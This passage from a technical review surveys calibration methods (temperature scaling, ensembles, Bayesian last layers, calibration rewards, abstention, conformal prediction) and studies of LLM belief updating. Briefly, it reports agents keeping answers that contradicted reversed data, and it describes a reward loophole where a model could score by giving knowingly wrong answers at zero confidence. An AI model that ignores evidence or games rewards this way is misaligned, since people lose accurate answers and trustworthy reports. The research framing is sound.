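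The time models had to calculate explains part of the difference from the latitude experiment. Kumaran and colleagues also stated how reliable the evidence was, but they read Gemma 3's confidence directly from its answer token, without letting it reason first. Filbry and colleagues' models also failed when they had to answer immediately. But time cannot explain the whole difference, because o1-preview reasons before answering and still kept its answers more often when they were visible than when they were hidden.

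A lack of time or tools explains even less of the failures with reversed data, since Zhang and Li's agents could reason and run code. However, they were not given a prior or likelihoods. ProteinWorld states both, so the agent can calculate how to update, and because the proteins are invented, it has no remembered facts about them that could conflict with the data. In the gene questions, the agent has to decide how much to trust the file over its memory, which already contains an answer. Replacing the gene names with codes removed that conflict and brought the agents much closer to correct behaviour.

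Zhang and Li's results on four synthetic genetics problems support the same conclusion. Prior knowledge helps little with these problems, and the Claude models' answers changed in line with the altered data in 53% of cases. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so the main limit was probably imprecise analysis rather than resistance to the evidence.

Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, which requires stored knowledge. They checked whether each model's beliefs agreed with its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the answers described a real animal, so they would not be expected to contradict what the model knew. A more direct test would use real proteins in ProteinWorld and give them properties that contradict textbook biology.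 If reasoning models still matched the correct posterior, competition from stored knowledge would be a less convincing explanation.

### Making agents record their beliefs

Some research systems keep belief updating outside the language model. BED-LLM, for example, fixes much of the probability calculation in advance. Filbry and colleagues found that recent reasoning models could do about as well with full control of their own updates. They still recommend that an agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs, so that people can inspect it and the beliefs stay consistent across conversations.

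Language models often give inconsistent probabilities for related events. Researchers tested this with events such as a film getting a rating of at least 95% and the same film getting at least 90%, where the second probability can never be lower than the first. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every model broke rules of this kind in more than half of the cases. When they asked within one conversation, Gemma 4 31B did so in only one case out of 30.

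A useful record would contain the agent's probability for each hypothesis before an experiment, the results each hypothesis predicts, and the new probabilities afterwards. Writing the predictions first makes it harder to explain away a result that contradicts them. It also supplies the likelihoods, which ProteinWorld gave its models but which the agent would have to estimate and may get wrong. With enough entries, a developer could calculate the Martingale Score from the stated probabilities, without a judge to infer them.

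But a log of its earlier beliefs could also make an agent less likely to revise them. Gemma 3 became 21 points more confident just from seeing its earlier answer, and a log shows the model its earlier answers at every step. As a precaution, developers could keep the log outside the prompt and ask for a fresh estimate from the evidence alone. They could also present the earlier beliefs as another model's work, since the effect disappeared under that label, but this would deceive the agent about its own record. None of these studies tested either precaution on an agent with a running log.

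An agent may also keep an accurate record and not act on it. Zhang and Li's agents had to state whether the data supported each answer they gave. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. These statements were therefore informative even when the answers ignored the evidence, and a program could use them to send doubtful answers to a person.

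## Methods that reduce over-confidence, and their limits

Sending doubtful answers to a person helps only if the system can identify them. Some methods address a single cause of over-confidence. For example, last-layer retraining addresses shortcuts, outlier exposure addresses unfamiliar images, and bug-seeking prompts address over-confidence in coding agents. More general methods correct the probabilities after training, average over many models, change what training rewards, or let the system decline to answer. Most of these use familiar data to set confidence levels, so they work less well when the inputs change.

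### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". At T = 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "cat" gets 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and "cat" gets 7.4 / 10.0, or 74%.

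| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 54.3% | 25.7% | 20.0% |

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. It also works when only the probabilities are available, because raising each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result as dividing the logits by T.

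Developers usually choose the temperature T by minimising log loss on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose a cat-dog classifier has a logit gap of 4, or 98% confidence, on every calibration picture but gets only 88% of them right. The gap that minimises log loss is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, so the fitted T is about 4 / 2 = 2 and the confidence falls to 88%.

Mattei and Loureiro show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that temperature scaling has a single best temperature as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence towards 100%. This usually happens because the calibration set is too small. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 pictures, and temperature scaling would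 then make its over-confidence worse. A simple safeguard is to disallow temperatures below 1.

Platt scaling is an older method for two classes. It fits a scale a and a shift b to the logit z:

P(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with no shift (b = 0). The shift can correct a bias towards one class, but it can also change the predicted class. With a = 1 and b = −1, a logit of 0.5 gives class 1 a probability of 38% instead of 62%. Matrix scaling extends the method to many classes, but with a thousand classes it has about a million numbers to fit. Guo and colleagues got better results with temperature scaling, although Mattei and Loureiro cite later work in which carefully regularised matrix scaling was competitive. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only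 one of these linear methods that never changes the predicted class.

All of these methods rely on future inputs resembling the calibration set. If a new camera lowers the cat-dog classifier's accuracy to 70% but the logit gap stays at 4, the corrected classifier still gives 88% confidence. The right temperature would now be 4.7, but finding it requires labelled pictures from the new camera.

Temperature scaling also applies a single number, fitted on familiar data, to every input, so it can't adjust for unfamiliar ones. A picture of an aeroplane with a logit gap of 4 gets the same 88% confidence as a picture of a cat with that gap. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of pictures by confidence, so confidence separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones no better or worse than before. With three or more classes, the order can change, but usually only slightly.

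Temperature scaling can even raise confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, applied it to a network trained on MNIST digits. Average confidence rose from 99.2% to 99.5% on the digits, so the fitted temperature was generally below 1. It also rose from 82% to 88% on handwritten letters and from 66% to 75% on pictures of clothing, where every answer was wrong.

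Some researchers have trained a second network to choose a different temperature for each input. In principle, this could lower confidence only on unfamiliar inputs, but like an out-of-distribution detector, the second network can respond only to differences it has learned to represent.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. The members tend to agree where there is plenty of training data, because they have all learned to fit the same labels. Nothing forces them to agree where there is no training data, so disagreement can be a sign that data are missing.

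Suppose five networks classify a picture of an aeroplane and assign probabilities of 98%, 95%, 60%, 20% and 5% to "cat". The average is 56%. The entropy formula that separates the two kinds of uncertainty gives a total of 0.99 bits, of which 0.51 come from disagreement between the networks. If all five networks assigned 56% to "cat" for a blurry picture of a cat, the total would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement.

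Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) reported an early large comparison of these methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, each at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly corrupted images, but its ECE rose significantly as the corruption worsened. It was still better than no correction. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on corrupted images and the lowest ECE at the more severe levels.

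Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not produce the same benefit, so the ensembles' advantage did not come only from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain, but it takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

The methods ranked differently on images from unfamiliar classes. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the most uncertain predictions of any method. With networks trained on MNIST, most methods, including ensembles, gave high confidence to images that were not digits. These networks date from 2019 or earlier, and some newer designs are under-confident before any correction, so this comparison is not enough to determine which method is best today.

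Ensembles can also make calibration worse. An ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Well-calibrated members therefore tend to produce an under-confident ensemble, and correcting this requires a temperature below 1.

More seriously, the members can all make the same mistake. If five copies of the earlier two-feature model start with weights near zero, training leads them all to rely mainly on the background. All five then label a cat in a garden "dog" with about 98% confidence, and they agree only because they were trained the same way.

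### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights as uncertain and averages its predictions over many plausible values. Doing this for every weight takes a lot of computation, so Kristiadi and colleagues studied a version that treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. They used the Laplace approximation, which gives these weights a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. If a small change in a weight greatly increases the loss, the data have determined that weight well and its distribution is narrow. The method works on a trained network without retraining.

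Uncertain weights make the logit uncertain too. If the logit has mean m and standard deviation s, the average probability of class 1 is approximately

P(class 1) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πs²/8)))

Far from the data, the mean of a ReLU network's logit grows in proportion to the scale a of the input, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. The standard deviation grows in the same proportion, because it depends on the same features. The two therefore stay in the same ratio, and the probability approaches a limit below 1. The table shows confidence when the mean is 2a:

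| Scale a | Fixed weights | Standard deviation 0.5a | Standard deviation 2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 99.8% | 83% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 99.8% | 83% |

For a standard deviation of 2a, the expression inside the exponential tends to −1/√(π/8), about −1.6, which gives a probability of 83%. The formula is an approximation, and the exact limit is 84%. Far from the data, almost every set of weights gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is the share of weight settings that favour class 1. That share is 84% because a normal variable whose mean is one standard deviation above zero is positive 84% of the time.

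The limit depends on how wide the distribution is. A confidence of 99.8% would be little help in spotting an unfamiliar input, even though it is below 100%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) addresses this problem.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on networks that distinguish two classes, using random noise images multiplied by 100 as the unfamiliar inputs. The table gives average confidence:

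| Training set | Familiar images, fixed weights | Familiar images, Gaussian last layer | Noise, fixed weights | Noise, temperature scaling | Noise, Gaussian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100% | 100% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 95.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

The method reduced confidence on noise, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced confidence on familiar images by about 20 percentage points or more. A small network normally gets more than 99% of familiar MNIST digits right, so an average confidence of 79% on them is almost certainly far too low. The researchers also used noise images to set the width of the Gaussian, so testing on noise favoured the method.

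The proof for the Gaussian last layer covers only two classes. With all ten MNIST digits as classes and noise multiplied by 2,000 as input, the method still gave 99.9% confidence, while a Bayesian method that covers every layer and needs more computation gave 56%. The last-layer method worked well on the same test with CIFAR-10, where its confidence was 17%.

The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. When the ten-class CIFAR-10 network was given photographs of house numbers, its average confidence was 62.5% with fixed weights, 54.6% with temperature scaling and 45.9% with a Gaussian last layer. The AUROC for separating these photographs from CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, at 0.958, 0.961 and 0.964 respectively. Like most OOD detectors, a Bayesian last layer can use only the features it receives.

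Bayesian methods that treat all the weights as uncertain have been hard to use in large networks. A normal distribution over a million weights has a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, and simpler approximations lose much of the benefit. A newer approach varies the weights only in ways that don't change the network's outputs for the training examples.

The two-feature model shows why this could help with shortcuts. Because the background's signal is three times as strong as the shape's, adding t to the background weight and subtracting 3t from the shape weight leaves the logit at 5 for every training picture. But for a cat in a garden, the logit for "dog" changes from 4 to 4 + 6t. If t has a standard deviation of 1, confidence in "dog" falls from 98% to 74%, while confidence on the training pictures stays at 99.3%. The data do not determine the standard deviation of t, so the developer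 has to choose it.

Recent algorithms can apply this idea to large networks without storing the whole matrix. They have given better calibration than several established methods with similar memory limits, and have detected out-of-distribution inputs well. The outputs on training examples stay exactly the same only in a linear approximation of the network, which becomes less accurate as the weights move further from their trained values.

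### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Language models can also learn to state better probabilities during reinforcement learning. Ordinary training for reasoning gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier term. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

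R = o − (q − o)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model's expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that its answer is right and q is the confidence it states. The second term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance, choosing A and stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49. Choosing A and stating 100% gives 0.40, and choosing B and stating 30% gives 0.09.

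Both parts of the reward matter, because with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score of zero by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Log loss can't replace the Brier term, because its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero.

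The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have to guess. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering general knowledge, science and mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
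|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE equalled the error rate on both tests and the AUROC was 0.50, as they would be for a model that gave 100% confidence for every answer. The calibration reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets, so stated confidence became useful for ranking answers as well as better calibrated on average.

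The expected calibration error (ECE) was still seven times as high on other tasks as on HotpotQA, the training task. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. If it gives 70% to each of two answers that cannot both be right, at least one of those figures is too high.

The calibration reward's advantage was less clear when the model was trained on mathematics. Expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematical problems was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 with the ordinary reward, but a separate confidence model also achieved 0.10 and ranked answers better. On other subjects, ECE was 0.25 with the calibration reward and 0.49 with the ordinary reward. A variant that first learned from written examples of uncertainty analysis reached 0.18, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any of this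 training.

Most of the improvement came from the calibration reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Given the same instructions for analysing uncertainty, the model trained with the ordinary reward reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. These experiments used a single model with seven billion parameters, and they do not show whether the method would help an agent to judge a long task.

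### Abstention and Chow's rule

A system that knows its chance of being right can use it to decide when to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs c. If the top answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore answer when

1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c

Under C. K. Chow's rule, a system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining as a fraction of the cost of an error. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. The cost of abstaining should include the reviewer's own mistakes. If an error costs 1, a reviewer who costs 0.05 per case and is wrong 5% of the time has a total cost of 0.10. Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty for wrong answers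 in benchmarks that gives the same confidence threshold, t, when t equals 1 − c.

The rule depends on the true probability, but the system has only its own estimate, so the rule fails when the system is over-confident. Suppose a classifier gives 95% confidence on 1,000 cases but is right on only 700. With c = 0.10, it would follow the rule and answer every case, for a total loss of 300. Passing every case to a person would have reduced the loss to 100. An under-confident classifier sends people cases that it could have handled.

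A developer can avoid part of this problem by choosing the threshold from results on held-out data. With two classes, this is equivalent to temperature scaling. If the fitted temperature is 2, a corrected confidence of 90% corresponds to an uncorrected confidence of 98.8%, so the developer can rescale the probabilities and require 90%, or leave them unchanged and require 98.8%. Neither approach helps if confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a threshold that worked on held-out data may fail on new data.

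Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, suggest combining abstention with a stated applicability domain, an idea from chemical risk assessment. The model's false positive and false negative rates must stay below set limits within this domain, and the model should not extrapolate outside it. They also propose using an upper bound on the error rate in safety calculations, because the true rate may be higher than the measured one. They report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the available bounds for deep networks differed from measured error rates by orders of magnitude. The system would also need to recognise inputs outside the domain, which is again the OOD detection problem.

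A planning agent can sometimes estimate its competence at a task before starting it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery robot that chooses its route under uncertainty. The robot can simulate a delivery many times and compare the outcomes with a standard the user sets. If it succeeds in 60 of 100 simulations and the user requires 90% reliability, it should decline the task or ask for help.

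These simulations are only as reliable as the robot's model of the world. If the model leaves out a closed bridge, the robot may succeed in all 100 simulations and then fail in reality. Israelsen and colleagues therefore propose five indicators, covering expected outcomes, the quality of the planning algorithm, the validity of the model and data, agreement with the user's intentions, and past experience. They explain in detail how to calculate only the first two. The validity of the model matters most in an unfamiliar place, but it remains much harder to measure.

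### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a probability. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate. If it is 10%, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. Developers can add the method to any classifier, including an over-confident one.

In split conformal prediction, the common version, the developer runs the trained classifier on n labelled calibration examples. Each example gets a score that measures how badly the classifier did on it, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

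With 99 calibration pictures and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7%. A picture with probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1% for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" gets the set {cat}, while one with 60%, 35% and 5% gets {cat, dog}.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the score of the new example's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee holds even when the classifier's probabilities are poor, but the threshold then rises and the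 sets become larger.

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it may not hold for a particular kind of input. If a rare group makes up 1% of the data, the prediction sets could contain the right answer for 91% of the other inputs and for none of the group, and overall coverage would still be just above 90%. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but a 90% guarantee requires at least nine calibration examples from each group, and many more to keep the thresholds stable.

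Sets with only one label can also be right less often than the guaranteed coverage rate. Suppose a cat-dog classifier returns one label for 800 of 1,000 pictures and both labels for the other 200. The sets with both labels always contain the right answer, so the classifier reaches 90% coverage if 700 of the 800 single labels, or 87.5%, are right.

Coverage can fall sharply when the new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Suppose 5% of calibration pictures show an animal against an unusual background, and the prediction sets contain the right answer for 14% of these and 94% of the rest. Overall coverage is 90%. If unusual backgrounds become half of the pictures, coverage drops to 54%, although the method's stated level is still 90%. If the new pictures show aeroplanes, coverage is zero, because no set made from "cat" and "dog" can contain the right answer.

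If only the mix of backgrounds has changed, the developer can correct for this by giving more weight to calibration examples whose backgrounds have become more common. This requires an estimate of the new mix and enough examples of each background. Reweighting cannot help with aeroplanes, since the calibration set contains none.

Conformal scores can sometimes reveal that the data have changed. If every label gets an unusually bad score, the input does not resemble the calibration data, and many such inputs suggest a shift. But if a classifier labels an image of an aeroplane "cat" with 98% confidence, a score based on that confidence will be ordinary for that label. Detection therefore depends on the choice of score, as it does for other out-of-distribution detectors.

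### How people respond to stated confidence

Even well-chosen probabilities are useful only if people respond to them sensibly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, then saw an AI system's answer, marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that half were right. In an earlier pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

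The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated on the eight puzzles where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated on the seven where it was low for a right answer or high for a wrong one. The other five answers had medium confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). The study's abstract gives these gains as percentages, but they are differences between accuracy rates.

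Participants tended to follow the AI when its confidence was high and ignore it when its confidence was low. They were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was highly confident, and to reject a correct suggestion when it was not. This tendency helps when the AI's confidence reflects whether it is right, but otherwise does harm.

The experiment compared two extremes, one of which had high confidence for every right answer and low confidence for every wrong one. That ranks the answers perfectly, which even a well-calibrated system may not do. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people follow stated confidence than that lowering a real system's ECE would improve their decisions by 20 points. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty or practice could have affected the results.

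Accurate confidence may not always lead to the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI system appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people otherwise give good advice too little weight, but exaggerated confidence would also make them more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

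Users may also prefer systems that sound certain. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice at 1.87. Their ratings of calibrated and miscalibrated advice differed much less, averaging 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who relied on such ratings to improve a system would have more reason to make it sound confident than to make its confidence accurate.
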